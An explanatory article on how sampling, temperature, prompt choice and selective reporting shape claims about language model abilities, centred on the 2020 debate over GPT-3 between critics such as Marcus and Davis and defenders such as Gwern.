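# Cherry-picking and elicitation in claims about what language models can do

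## How a language model's answer depends on the prompt and on chance

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. The companies that build these models, and the researchers, journalists and users who try them, make claims about what they can do, such as write a sonnet or find the flaw in a piece of software. The evidence is usually an example of a model doing the task.

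A prompt is the text a person gives the model, and a sample is one output the model produces in response. The same prompt can produce different samples, so a person who shows one has often had others to choose from. Cherry-picking means showing chosen successes without saying how many attempts they came from. Elicitation means finding the prompt, settings or tools under which a model shows an ability it already has. Both involve trying many things and showing what worked, so a reader who sees only the result often cannot tell which produced it. Critics argue that such results prove little and that nobody can refute claims based on them. Defenders reply that one success shows the model has the ability, if others can repeat it. The debate took its present form in 2020 over OpenAI's model GPT-3.

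### From prompt to sample

A model handles text in units called tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Given a prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. This step involves no chance, so the same prompt yields the same probabilities. A much simpler routine then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. The two steps repeat on the longer text until the answer is complete.

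Suppose that, given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a model assigns a probability of 0.55 to "Sydney", 0.35 to "Canberra" and 0.10 to "Melbourne" (the figures are invented). To draw a token, the routine picks a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.55 yields Sydney, one between 0.55 and 0.90 yields Canberra, and anything higher yields Melbourne. Five draws of 0.31, 0.72, 0.08, 0.95 and 0.61 then give Sydney, Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Canberra. Someone could post a genuine transcript of the model naming the capital correctly (the second draw) or failing to (the first). Neither transcript would show the model's success rate, the probability that one sample is correct for a fixed prompt and a fixed question, which here is 0.35.

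Chance can affect a longer answer at more points. If an answer takes twenty steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.97, independently of the others, it gets all twenty right only 54% of the time. Real steps are not independent, because the model computes each token from the text before it, including any wrong tokens. It cannot delete a wrong token, but it can write a correction later.

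Models still vary in this way. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) tested several models on 270 user questions about computer security and privacy, asking each question ten times. It counted a question as consistently answered if the ten answers were more likely to support each other than to conflict, which is a lenient standard. GPT 5.5 met it on 262 questions, Claude 4.7 on 249 and Qwen 3, the least consistent, on 242. One of the failures was on a question about recommended file permissions in the Linux operating system. Two answers from Gemini 3.1 both scored at least 9 for quality and agreed on the default settings, but one advised stricter settings for private data and the other kept the looser ones. Someone who asked only once would not have known that the model could give different advice.

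### Temperature

Most systems let the user control how random the draw is, through a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 the routine uses the model's probabilities as they stand. At another temperature $T$ it first raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they again add up to 1:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Temperatures below 1 therefore widen the gap between likely and unlikely tokens, and temperatures above 1 narrow it. At 0, where the formula would divide by zero, the routine simply takes the most probable token each time. For the invented example this gives:

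| Temperature | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 28% | 2% |
| 1 | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| 2 | 45% | 36% | 19% |

Temperature 0 removes random sampling, so testers can't choose among different answers to the same prompt. (Hosted models sometimes vary slightly even at 0, because rounding can change which option ranks first when two are almost equally likely.) The answer can still be wrong. In the first row of the table, the model names the right city in about a third of samples at temperature 1 but never at temperature 0. A tester who runs this prompt a hundred times at temperature 0 gets the same wrong answer each time, and learns only that "Canberra" is not the model's most likely answer.

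Suppose a different prompt, "Australia's parliament sits in the city of", gives Canberra a probability of 0.60, Sydney 0.30 and Melbourne 0.10. The new wording raises the success rate from 35% to 60% at temperature 1, and from 0% to 100% at temperature 0. People often choose temperature 0 to make a test fair, but it can make the result depend more on the prompt's wording, which people also choose.

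Two other settings limit which tokens can be drawn. Top-k sampling allows only the $k$ most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling allows only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. For the first prompt, a total of 0.9 would exclude Melbourne and raise Canberra's share from 35% to 39%.

Outside toy examples, consistent answers are more often right than inconsistent ones, but this rule fails on hard tasks, where it would be most useful. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analysed 8,000 runs of agents, which are programs in which a model works through a task in several steps. Accuracy was 82–87%, depending on the model, on tasks where an agent took at most two different routes across repeated runs, and 41–65% on tasks where it took four or more. On the hard tasks the pattern reversed, and the scoring program marked 52 of the 61 cases of consistent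 behaviour wrong.

### Four places where a person can select

Whoever publishes an example of a language model's output has chosen which sample to show, which prompt and test item to use, and what counts as success.

The simplest kind of cherry-picking is selecting among samples, as when someone runs one prompt twenty times and posts the best result. How much that result shows depends on the model's success rate, which can't be reliably estimated from a single success. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), which repeated multiple-choice questions to small models, treats a model as an oracle that answers correctly at some fixed rate. In its worked example, random guessing gets ten out of ten right with a probability of 0.0000001, so that score all but rules out guessing, whereas one right answer from an unknown number of tries rules out almost nothing. By the same calculation, a model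 needs a success rate of about 0.93 to be practically certain of getting at least six out of ten right.

A person can also try several prompts and show every sample from the one that worked best. The result is still selected, and it may not hold up when the prompt is reworded. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave everyday reasoning problems to models and to people, and found that replacing a single word could make the answers more or less accurate. Because people showed the same sensitivity, such a change in accuracy does not by itself settle whether a model lacks the ability.

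People can cherry-pick test items, which are the questions or tasks given to a model, without lucky samples or skilful prompts. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 90% on the easy tasks whether its behaviour was consistent or not. A demonstration drawn from those tasks would look nearly flawless, while one drawn from the hard tasks would look much worse, even with the same model and settings. Critics can cherry-pick in the same way, for example by trying fifty questions and publishing only the ten that the model got wrong.

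The measured result also depends on what counts as a success. The scoring program in the agent experiments compared each answer with a reference answer and accepted close matches in wording. It marked 52 of the 61 consistent answers on hard tasks wrong, but about 30% of those 52 were correct and phrased differently. Counting them as right lowers the share of wrong answers among all 61 from 85% to roughly 60%, so the program understated the models' accuracy. A person who reads a poem or a story already hoping to see a success has far more room to err, and would probably err in the model's favor.

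A person can select at all four points in one afternoon without writing anything false, and often without noticing. Some of these selections are easier for a reader to check than others. Anyone with access to the model can rerun a published prompt and see how often it works, but rerunning it won't reveal the prompts and questions that someone tried and dropped.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, on 14 February 2019. The company had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. OpenAI held back the full model, citing the risk of malicious use, and released a much smaller one, so outsiders had to judge the full model mainly by what the company published. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), included eight samples. The best known is a news story about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the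 Andes.

OpenAI was fairly open about how it got the samples, and labelled each with the number of tries it took. The label on the unicorn story reads "machine-written, 10 tries". Of the other seven, three took one try, one took two and one took five, while a speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy and a rant against recycling took 25 each. The eight texts took 70 tries in total. In a footnote, OpenAI added that its staff had chosen the samples by hand and were "thus engaging in some meta-cherry-picking", though they believed the samples to be "not too unrepresentative".

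These labels give more information than most later demonstrations did, but they still leave gaps. OpenAI picked the unicorn story from ten samples. For a text labelled "25 tries", a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI kept the best of 25 or stopped at the first acceptable one after 24 bad ones. Stopping at the first acceptable text would suggest a success rate of around 4%, while keeping the best of 25 is compatible with nearly any rate. The labels also don't count any prompts that OpenAI tried and left out. OpenAI does report on the page that about 50% of samples were "reasonable" for topics common in the training text, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus and *The Lord of the Rings*, and warns of poor results on technical or esoteric topics. Of the eight prompts, the one about Miley Cyrus needed two tries and the one about characters from *The Lord of the Rings* needed one.

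Whether an answer counts as reasonable depends very much on the reader, as the unicorn story shows. The story succeeds as fluent prose in the style of a newspaper, but it fails as a coherent report because its first sentence names the animals after their "distinctive horn" and its second gives them four horns.

GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, followed in May 2020. The paper that introduced it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, included four poems in the style of Wallace Stevens. The OpenAI researchers "first experimented with a few prompts" and settled on one that contained poems by two other poets, followed by a title and Stevens's name. They then drew four samples at temperature 1, with nucleus sampling at 0.9, and printed all four unedited. They therefore selected the prompt but not the samples, and the paper does not give the number of prompts they tried.

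Few people could try this for themselves. In June OpenAI (2020) offered GPT-3 through an API, an online interface that lets other programs send prompts to the model. The release was a "private beta rather than general availability", limited to approved customers and uses, partly to prevent misuse, it said. A separate programme for academics drew tens of thousands of applicants and started with a very limited number of researchers. By 20 July, when the newsletter Tech Brew's *GPT-3 Generates Hype in Closed Beta* (2020) appeared, the model had attracted wide attention in the technology world. That same month an article in MIT Technology Review, *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, described OpenAI as "drip-feeding" the software to selected people, who were filling social media with their results. The developer Sharif Shameem used it to produce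 web-page layouts from descriptions such as "a button that looks like a watermelon". The artist Mario Klingemann posted a pastiche of the humorist Jerome K. Jerome and said he had supplied only the title, the author's name and the word "It". The article reports his prompt but not how many stories he generated before choosing that one.

Some people disclosed that they had selected the outputs they posted. Synced (2020) reported in August that the philosopher Raphaël Millière said the texts he had published were not GPT-3's first output and that he had shared only the two most interesting complete responses, though he still thought them remarkable. He added that a serious assessment would need many trials per task, no cherry-picking and access to the API, which "most of us lack". Some people without access used AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, but Millière did not consider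 it a valid substitute. The following February, MIT Technology Review (2021) wrote that the results that had attracted attention "were often cherry-picked".

When someone shows a language model succeeding at a task, how much of the success is due to the model, and how much to that person's choice of sample, prompt, test item and standard? If a model fails every test of an ability, when is it reasonable to conclude that it lacks that ability, rather than that nobody has found the right prompt?

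## The objection that selected successes cannot be refuted

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis made the fullest case against GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review in August 2020. Marcus was the founder of Robust.AI and an emeritus professor at New York University, where Davis was a computer scientist. They granted that GPT-3 wrote fluent English and could produce entertaining surrealist fiction, but they argued that its grasp of the world was so poor that "you can never really trust what it says".

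### The cranberry juice example

The article's first example is a short story for GPT-3 to finish. In it, you pour a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add about a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, and you have a bad cold and can't smell anything, but you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis commented that GPT-3 seemed to treat grape juice as a poison, although many online recipes combine the two juices and one company sells them ready mixed.

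They expected defenders to reply that a different wording would fix the problem, and reported one that did. The longer prompt began by introducing a set of questions about mixtures, some with serious consequences and others perfectly fine. It then repeated the story and offered two answers, that the mixture was dangerous or safe. GPT-3 correctly picked "safe".

Marcus and Davis thought this success changed little, because "you have no way of knowing in advance" which wordings will produce the right answer. They compared GPT-3's admirers to the optimist in an old joke who finds a heap of manure and concludes that there must be a pony in it somewhere. Such admirers argue that if some wording gets the right answer, the model has the knowledge and the other wordings merely confuse it. Marcus and Davis held that GPT-3 has only learned which words tend to follow which, and that "You are now dead"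 often follows sentences like those at the end of the story.

Their remark about not knowing in advance makes two points. Suppose someone tries ten wordings of the grape juice question and gets "safe" from four and "dangerous" from six (the figures are invented). A person who already knows that grape juice is harmless can publish the four and say that the model knew it too. A person who wants to find out whether two cleaning products are safe to mix may get the same split and have no way to tell which answer is right. So the model is of little use to anyone who needs the answer. It also deserves less credit for the four published answers than it seems to, because the person who picked them supplied the knowledge.

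A very small change to a prompt can determine whether it works. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, published the tests behind the article. In one of them, a court releases 38 of 60 potential jurors, and GPT-3 has to complete a sentence with the size of the resulting jury. It gave a confused answer full of wrong numbers. Marcus and Davis then noticed that they had left a space at the end of the prompt. When they deleted it, GPT-3 gave the correct answer, 22. A defender can fairly say that the first failure came from a typing error, but nobody would have guessed beforehand that a trailing space would change the result.

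### Luck and leading prompts

Someone who doubts a published success may suspect that the answer was lucky, that the prompt gave it away, or that no failure could refute the underlying claim. People often treat these objections as one, as the article does, but each requires different evidence.

Luck is the easiest explanation to check. Guessing between two options would get the grape juice question right half the time, but repeating the question with new mixtures would soon show whether the model was guessing. The list of tests that Marcus and Davis published omits the two-option prompt, so readers don't know how many attempts the correct answer took or at what settings.

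GPT-3's other successes with the cranberry story are open to a similar doubt. Marcus and Davis also ran the story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of grape juice. At temperature 0, GPT-3's continuation had the drinker hospitalized each time, and they scored all three answers as successes. But in the version with grape juice, which is harmless and so serves as a control, the drinker died. A system that gave every such story a bad ending would have had the same three successes without any information about the ingredients.

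Repeating a prompt cannot show whether it gave the answer away, because any hints in the wording are there every time. The reworded grape juice prompt reveals that the question is about danger, that some mixtures are fine and that only two answers are possible. The obvious check is to put bleach into the same prompt. If the answer changes to "dangerous", the model must be using the ingredient; otherwise, the wording produced the answer "safe". Marcus and Davis report no such check.

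Their original prompt is also leading, but in the opposite direction. A storyteller has little reason to mention that a character can't smell a drink unless something is wrong with it. The published list shows that GPT-3's output continued past the point where the article stops. After "You are now dead," it gives the moral that if you are going to drink something, you should make sure you know what it is. That reads like the end of a cautionary tale, and a person asked to finish the story might have written something similar while knowing that grape juice is harmless. The failure is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3 lacked this knowledge, just as the success with two options is weak evidence that GPT-3 had it.

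### Why failures can't refute "some prompt works"

A month before the article appeared, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020), who was experimenting with GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, posted a reminder to other users: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He added that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 failed, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked, and he concluded that the failure had been his own. This position seems impossible to refute, because if every failure is blamed on the person who wrote the prompt, it is hard to see what could count as evidence against the model.

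The philosopher Karl Popper described the logic of such claims in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He called a statement strictly existential if it asserts only that something of a certain kind exists, without limits of place or time, as in "there are white ravens". One white raven verifies this statement, but no number of black ravens contradicts it, because nobody can search the whole world to establish that there is no white one. The reverse is true of "all ravens are black", which one white raven refutes and no number of black ones can verify.

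Popper held that a statement belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation could refute it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he rejected verifiability as the criterion partly because it would count statements like "unicorns exist" as scientific. He classed such isolated existential statements as metaphysical.

He later defended this choice with an example in an appendix to *Conjectures and Refutations* that a contributor to Pelle's forum thread *Karl Popper* (2019) copied out. Popper's example is the claim that some sequence of Latin couplets makes the Devil appear if someone recites it in the right manner at the right time and place. Some of his philosophical opponents called this an empirical statement and a false one. Popper agreed that it was false but asked how they could know that by observation. If a recitation fails, a believer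 can always say that the reader chose the wrong verses or read them badly. Gwern explained his own failures in the same way, saying that he had not yet found the right prompt and settings.

GPT-3's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{94}$ different 20-token prompts. After a thousand failures, an advocate can still say that the right prompt is among those nobody has tried. Unlike in Popper's case, though, the set of possibilities is finite, because GPT-3 is one particular program that accepts prompts up to a fixed maximum length. A tester could in principle refute the claim that some prompt works by trying them all at temperature 0, but there are too many to try in practice. Narrowing the set of allowed prompts makes the claim easier to test.

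Popper described how an existential claim can become testable. Chemists had searched in vain for the element with atomic number 72, now called hafnium, until the physicist Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory. The claim that the element existed had not been enough to show them where to look. Similarly, an advocate who says which kind of prompt should bring out an ability, and on which questions, has made a claim that others can test.

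Another weakness of the bare claim is that it is almost bound to be true. Popper pointed out that nearly any existential statement, even the one about the spell, will be true somewhere in a large enough universe. The set of all prompts is large enough, since it includes prompts that state the correct answer and ask the model to repeat it. Unless the advocate rules those out, "some prompt produces the right answer" is true for almost any question and gives almost no information about the model. The worry about leading prompts is therefore closely connected to the worry about refutation.

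The same logic also limits what critics can claim. A single success refutes the claim that no prompt gets GPT-3 to answer the grape juice question correctly, and Marcus and Davis printed one. So when they deny that GPT-3 understands mixtures, they must mean something stronger than that every prompt fails. In the MIT Technology Review article, they appeal partly to their account of how the model works and partly to reliability: it "might get your math problem right, but it might not". A few failures show that a model is not perfectly reliable, but not how often it fails, which is what matters for most uses.

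### How sharing selects results

Selection can mislead people even when nobody has a theory to defend. In July 2020 the user skybrian posted *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many people were comparing their experiments. The title refers to the discovery that many published findings in psychology and other fields did not hold up when other researchers repeated the studies.

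The post describes how transcripts can become misleading. GPT-3 works like autocomplete, so it feels natural to undo a dull continuation, try again or trim the end. Because the output is random by default, a user can also rerun a prompt until it gives a good result. Even users who do neither will probably choose to share their interesting transcripts, and readers then upvote and repost the most striking of those. If a thousand people each run a prompt once and it works for twenty of them, all twenty can truthfully report success at the first attempt, and a reader who sees only their posts will badly overestimate the model.

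Gwern replied in the comments that bad prompting was a bigger source of bias than cherry-picking. By his figures, cherry-picking can make a model that produces one good sample in a hundred look as if it always succeeds, whereas a bad prompt or bad settings can make a model that could succeed every time do so only once in billions of samples. He gave the example of temperature 0, which can miss a right answer, as it missed "Canberra", even though sampling at temperature 1 and ranking the results might find that answer nearly always. He said this had happened in some of the failures then circulating. He also complained that critics shared bad samples even more eagerly than admirers shared good ones, and that magazines and blogs kept linking to one post by Kevin Lacker as proof that GPT-3 was stupid.

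Gwern's ratios are unmeasured illustrations, and they create a problem for his own side. If a bad wording can lower the success rate a billionfold, replacing it with a good one can raise the rate by as much, so a reader has to ask what the good wording contributed.

OpenAI's interface could draw several samples and return the one it ranked highest. Gwern wrote that on tricky questions this often found the right answer where ordinary GPT-3 failed. skybrian answered that anyone who uses ranking is testing a different algorithm, so different results are no surprise. He thought it was legitimate to generate several answers and pick one if people did it consistently, and he wanted the software to save the discarded answers so others could judge how good the model was without ranking.

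Other commenters on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* suggested how to do better. One was already noting every retry and including some failed runs, but doubted that this fully corrected the impression, since reading that 30% of answers were right is not the same as seeing the 70% that were "dumb". Another objected that people were trying to make the model succeed instead of making it fail in informative ways. For instance, GPT-3 might add short numbers correctly because it had memorised the sums, and to find out, a tester would have to study its wrong answers to longer ones.

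A third proposal came close to meeting Popper's objection. Someone would write down an exact method for getting GPT-3 to judge whether the parentheses in a text balance, including a rule for when to stop, and several people would apply it independently. If they did better than chance, they could estimate the method's reliability; otherwise, the claim that the method works would have failed, even if other prompts might succeed.

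### The critics' own selection

Marcus and Davis faced the same charge of selection, and their own disclosures provide the evidence for it. OpenAI had refused them access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. They published the 157 outputs with a verdict on each: 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 "flawed" answers, meaning nearly right or barely possible.

These totals can't serve as a success rate, because Marcus and Davis filtered the prompts. They wrote them to be difficult, tried them first on the text game AI Dungeon and dropped the ones it handled well, without recording what they dropped. They acknowledge all this and call the totals "essentially meaningless". The magazine article links to the full list but doesn't mention the filter.

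The blogger nostalgebraist gave the authors credit for publishing everything but argued that the filter made even the individual results highly misleading. For all anyone knew, he wrote, AI Dungeon had produced a hundred unrecorded successes for every recorded failure. About 80 prompts passed the filter, and 45% of the outputs were successes. As a rough illustration, if the authors had dropped another 80 prompts that GPT-3 would have handled, its success rate over everything they wrote would be around 70%. If they had dropped 800 such prompts, it would be about 95%.

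Nostalgebraist added that if the game and GPT-3 had been identical, the list would have contained only failures. That is slightly overstated, since with random sampling the same model can fail a prompt once and pass it the next time. But this randomness also strengthens his case, because a filter that drops every prompt the game passed keeps some that the game failed only by chance.

The list also shows how much the settings mattered. Summers-Stay ran most prompts twice, once at temperature 0 and once at the settings he preferred, with a temperature of 0.7. Counting the authors' verdicts separately for each gives:

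| Setting | Success | Flawed | Failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 48 | 5 | 29 | 82 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 23 | 11 | 41 | 75 |

The success rate is 59% in the first row and 31% in the second, for almost the same prompts. GPT-3 therefore looked better at temperature 0 on this set. Gwern's warning might suggest the opposite, but he was comparing temperature 0 with sampling plus ranking. Of the 75 prompts that appear at both settings, 18 succeeded at both, 25 failed at both and 32 succeeded at only one. For each of those 32, an admirer and a critic could both have published a genuine transcript that supported their side.

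The article made this kind of choice at least twice. One of its six failures concerns a dining table too wide for a doorway, an item that a tester in *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) later gave to GPT-3 again. The article printed the answer from temperature 0, in which you saw the door in half. At 0.7, GPT-3 had suggested taking the table apart, which the authors scored as a success. Another failure is a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette. The article printed the 0.7 answer, which drifted into the history of a cremation association. The temperature 0 answer, in which the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, succeeded. The article left both successes in the linked list.

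Nostalgebraist also objected to how the authors judged GPT-3's outputs. In one prompt, a diner tries to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses, and GPT-3 continued with the diner asking a neighbour to share a spoon. The authors marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. Nostalgebraist replied that nobody drinks soup with eyeglasses either, and that such a surreal opening calls for the same kind of continuation. He thought the authors had treated other outputs as nonsense when they simply implied a longer story. In one of these, a sentence about a cat at a mouse hole led to one about a pig that a car had hit.

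Summers-Stay likened GPT-3 to an improvising actor who never breaks character and fakes whatever he doesn't know. Marcus and Davis quoted the comparison in support of their own view, but it also fits this criticism. It gives a good reason not to take medical advice from GPT-3, but also a reason to expect absurd answers to absurd prompts and to be careful about inferring ignorance from them.

Some of the failures remain failures regardless of the filter or the scoring. Given a plain prompt at temperature 0 about a shelf of 15 trophies, from which the owner sells five before adding a new one, GPT-3 answered 15 instead of 11. At the same setting, it had correctly counted seven frogs on a log after two of six left and three joined. Marcus and Davis remarked that the trophy answer made the frog answer less impressive. With one attempt at each problem, the two results don't show whether GPT-3 usually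 got such sums right.

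## The reply that one repeatable success shows the ability

Defenders of GPT-3 thought failures like the trophy sum were often the tester's fault. Gwern wrote that when someone shows GPT-3 failing at a task, the question is "not whether a given prompt works, but whether any prompt works". This follows from his principle that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence.

Gwern compared GPT-3 to a child taking an intelligence test. Psychologists who give these tests learn to build rapport with the child and to check whether the child is frightened, angry, bored or still learning the language. A child is unlikely to do very well by accident but can easily do badly on purpose, so a low score from a child who dislikes the examiner means little. Gwern wanted critics to take similar care before declaring that GPT-3 could not do something. They should try several prompts, check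 that the settings suited the task and look at where the answers went wrong.

GPT-3 can give wrong answers for reasons other than a lack of ability. OpenAI trained it to continue text, and people write a great deal of text that is ignorant, careless or joking. If a prompt looks like the beginning of such a text, a wrong answer may be the most likely continuation. Nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, was much less impressed by GPT-3 than Gwern was, but agreed about this. He thought that prompting tends to "vastly underestimate" what a language model can do in principle.

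Kevin Lacker's *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), which Gwern complained about, is a good example. Lacker began every session with the prompt OpenAI suggested for questions and answers, and pointed out that he was therefore not "cherrypicking it to prove anything". The prompt contains five sensible questions, on topics such as life expectancy, presidents and baseball, each with a confident answer. When Lacker asked nonsense questions, GPT-3 answered those confidently too, and he concluded that it could not say that it didn't know. Another user, Nick Cammarata, then wrote a prompt in which someone calls out nonsense, and GPT-3 began to do the same. Lacker had chosen his prompt fairly, but nothing in its five examples suggests that any other kind of reply would be appropriate.

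The comparison with the child fails when the tester can change the questions or ignore wrong answers. A psychologist who puts a child at ease still reads out the standard questions and counts every answer. If the psychologist reworded each question until the child got it right, and recorded only that answer, almost any child would get a high score. Whether a success found this way proves anything depends on how easily it could have happened by luck and how much the wording helped.

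### From a correct output to an ability

The argument behind Gwern's principle has four steps:

1. The output is correct.
2. A system without the ability would almost never produce it.
3. The prompt does not contain it.
4. So the model supplied it.

A neat layout can distract a reader from a mistake in a model's output. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) includes a prompt that gets GPT-3 to work in steps. The problem is to find f(f(3)) if f(x) = x × x. GPT-3 writes out some steps and reaches 27. The right answer is 81, because f(3) is 9 and f(9) is 81. The prompt did produce the step-by-step format, so a reader skimming for signs of mathematical ability could easily count the output as a success.

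The second step is about luck, and it fails for a question with two options, such as the one about grape juice, which a guesser gets right half the time. Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{ability}\mid\text{output})}{P(\text{no ability}\mid\text{output})}=\frac{P(\text{ability})}{P(\text{no ability})}\times\frac{P(\text{output}\mid\text{ability})}{P(\text{output}\mid\text{no ability})}$$

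The left side is the odds that the model has the ability after seeing the output, and the first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand. The last fraction is how many times more likely the output is from a model with the ability than from one without it. For a correct answer to a two-option question, this is at most 1 divided by 0.5, which is 2. A sceptic who starts at 1,000 to 1 against the ability should therefore still be at least 500 to 1 against it.

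A long working program is much harder to produce by chance. Suppose it has thirty places where two continuations look equally plausible and only one works (the figures here are invented). A system that chose at random would get all thirty right about once in a billion attempts. If a model with the ability succeeds once in ten attempts, the last fraction is about 100 million, and the same sceptic should give odds of 100,000 to 1 in favour.

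Cherry-picking weakens this evidence but doesn't destroy it. If someone generated a thousand programs and showed only the one that worked, the random system would have had about a one in a million chance of producing a working program, while the able model would almost certainly have produced one. The sceptic should still end at about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the model having the ability. The defenders' best point against the charge of cherry-picking is that hiding the number of attempts makes little difference when success by luck is unlikely enough.

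The same rule explains why Gwern gave little weight to failures. Suppose a model with the ability fails nine times in ten under a clumsy prompt, and a model without it always fails. One failure then multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 0.9, which is only weak evidence against it.

A prompt can contain part of the solution without stating the answer, which makes the third step harder to check. Reynolds and McDonell mention early demonstrations in which GPT-3 solved mathematics problems by breaking them into steps while a person guided it interactively. A person who decides what to work out next and notices when a step has gone wrong has supplied some of the solution. This is less of a concern with the long program, because a two-line description of what a program should do leaves the model to write nearly all of the code.

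Even if all four steps hold, the model may have supplied the output from memory. Gwern tried to get GPT-3 to write new versions of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" and failed at every setting. Even when he edited in lines in which the hero's sword bounced off the monster, GPT-3 returned to pieces of the original. A system could not recite "Jabberwocky" perfectly by luck, but a perfect recital shows that GPT-3 had stored a famous poem, not that it could write one. The same applies to a program that thousands of people have published. A demonstration of programming ability therefore needs an unusual task, and Sharif Shameem's button that looks like a watermelon was better in this respect than a textbook exercise would have been.

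### What repetition adds

One early user asked AI Dungeon how many cookies there are on four plates with two cookies each. AI Dungeon took twenty tries to give the right number, in an output that read, "There are 4 cookies, so the answer is 8." Most of the other tries gave 4 or a list of possible answers. A system that picked a number from one to ten at random would have an 88% chance of giving 8 at least once in twenty tries, so this success is almost no evidence that AI Dungeon could solve the problem.

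Another user set out the same question as a numbered textbook exercise and this time got the explanation that there were four plates, so there were eight cookies. The sensible explanation adds a little evidence, but the number is still easy to guess. Correct totals in the same format for seven plates of six, five plates of nine and so on would be much more convincing. With a one in ten chance of guessing each total, ten right answers in a row would be even less likely by luck than the long program.

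Rerunning the original question is less informative. It gives the success rate for that question, but a model that had memorised the answer would pass every time. Whether other people can repeat the result also matters, because it may have depended on a setting or an earlier line of text that the first person forgot to mention.

The person must also fix the procedure before seeing the new questions. Otherwise he or she can adjust the wording each time until the right answer appears, as the psychologist did with the child. Elicitation is reliable when a procedure fixed in advance succeeds on new questions well above the guess rate, which is the success rate of a system that lacks the ability. Reliable elicitation gives defenders a strong argument, much stronger than a single screenshot, which shows at most that the model produced that output once.

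Some enthusiasts claimed far more than that. One told GPT-3 that all blargs are schminky but not all schminkies are blarg. On the first try, GPT-3 answered that a blarg is a hairy man with a big nose who likes to wear pink underwear, and a schminky is an ugly person with no sense of fashion or hygiene. The user took this to show total understanding of the logic. Several more tries produced nonsense, and the user concluded that GPT-3 was perfectly capable of sophisticated logic but "thinks it's supposed to act like a dumb human".

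The successful answer fits the rule only if every such hairy man counts as an ugly person with no fashion sense, which a generous reader may grant. But the user treated the one good answer as proof of the ability and explained away all the bad ones. Gwern's principle allows for failures caused by a bad prompt, but here the prompt was the same each time, so the failures are evidence about how often it works.

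Other enthusiasts were more careful. The blog that carries *The Generative Age* also has an imaginary interview with the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, in which GPT-3 wrote everything except the prompts. The blogger says he picked the best responses, so a reader can tell that GPT-3 sometimes produced a passable imitation of Marcus Aurelius, but not how often.

### How many poems Gwern read

Gwern estimated how often GPT-3 succeeded at fiction and poetry from the number of samples he had to read to find one worth showing. In figures that nostalgebraist quotes, the smallest GPT-2 required a few hundred samples for each good poem, and the largest required 50 to 100. For GPT-3 the number fell to about five, and perhaps as low as three, "once the prompt is dialed in". The rate of good poems rose from 1–2% with the largest GPT-2 to at least 20% with GPT-3, a ten- to twentyfold increase.

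These figures are better evidence than any single poem, because they include the failures. The same person judged both models, so any leniency probably applied to both. But the figures are rough estimates by an enthusiast who knew which model had written each poem.

Gwern had also given GPT-2 extra training on poetry, which should have helped it, but used GPT-3 without any. But his count for GPT-3 leaves out whatever he read while looking for a prompt that worked. Someone without his prompts would have had to read more than five GPT-3 poems to find a good one.

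### The translation experiment

Reynolds and McDonell measured this more formally. The paper that introduced GPT-3 had reported its results on each task with different numbers of solved examples in the prompt, from none (zero-shot) to several (few-shot). GPT-3 generally did much better with more examples, which many people took to mean that it was learning the task from them. Reynolds and McDonell suspected that the examples mostly clarified which task to do, and that a clearer zero-shot prompt could have the same effect.

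They tested this on translation from French to English. The plain prompt was the word "French", a colon and the sentence to translate, then "English" and a colon on the next line. A second prompt described a masterful French translator who "flawlessly translates the phrase into English". They used Babbage and Curie, two smaller versions of GPT-3, which they took to be the 6.7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models in OpenAI's paper. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how much a translation's wording overlaps with a human translator's. Higher scores are better.

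| Prompt | Solved examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, as OpenAI reported | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| OpenAI's format, as OpenAI reported | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Plain | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Plain | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Plain | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

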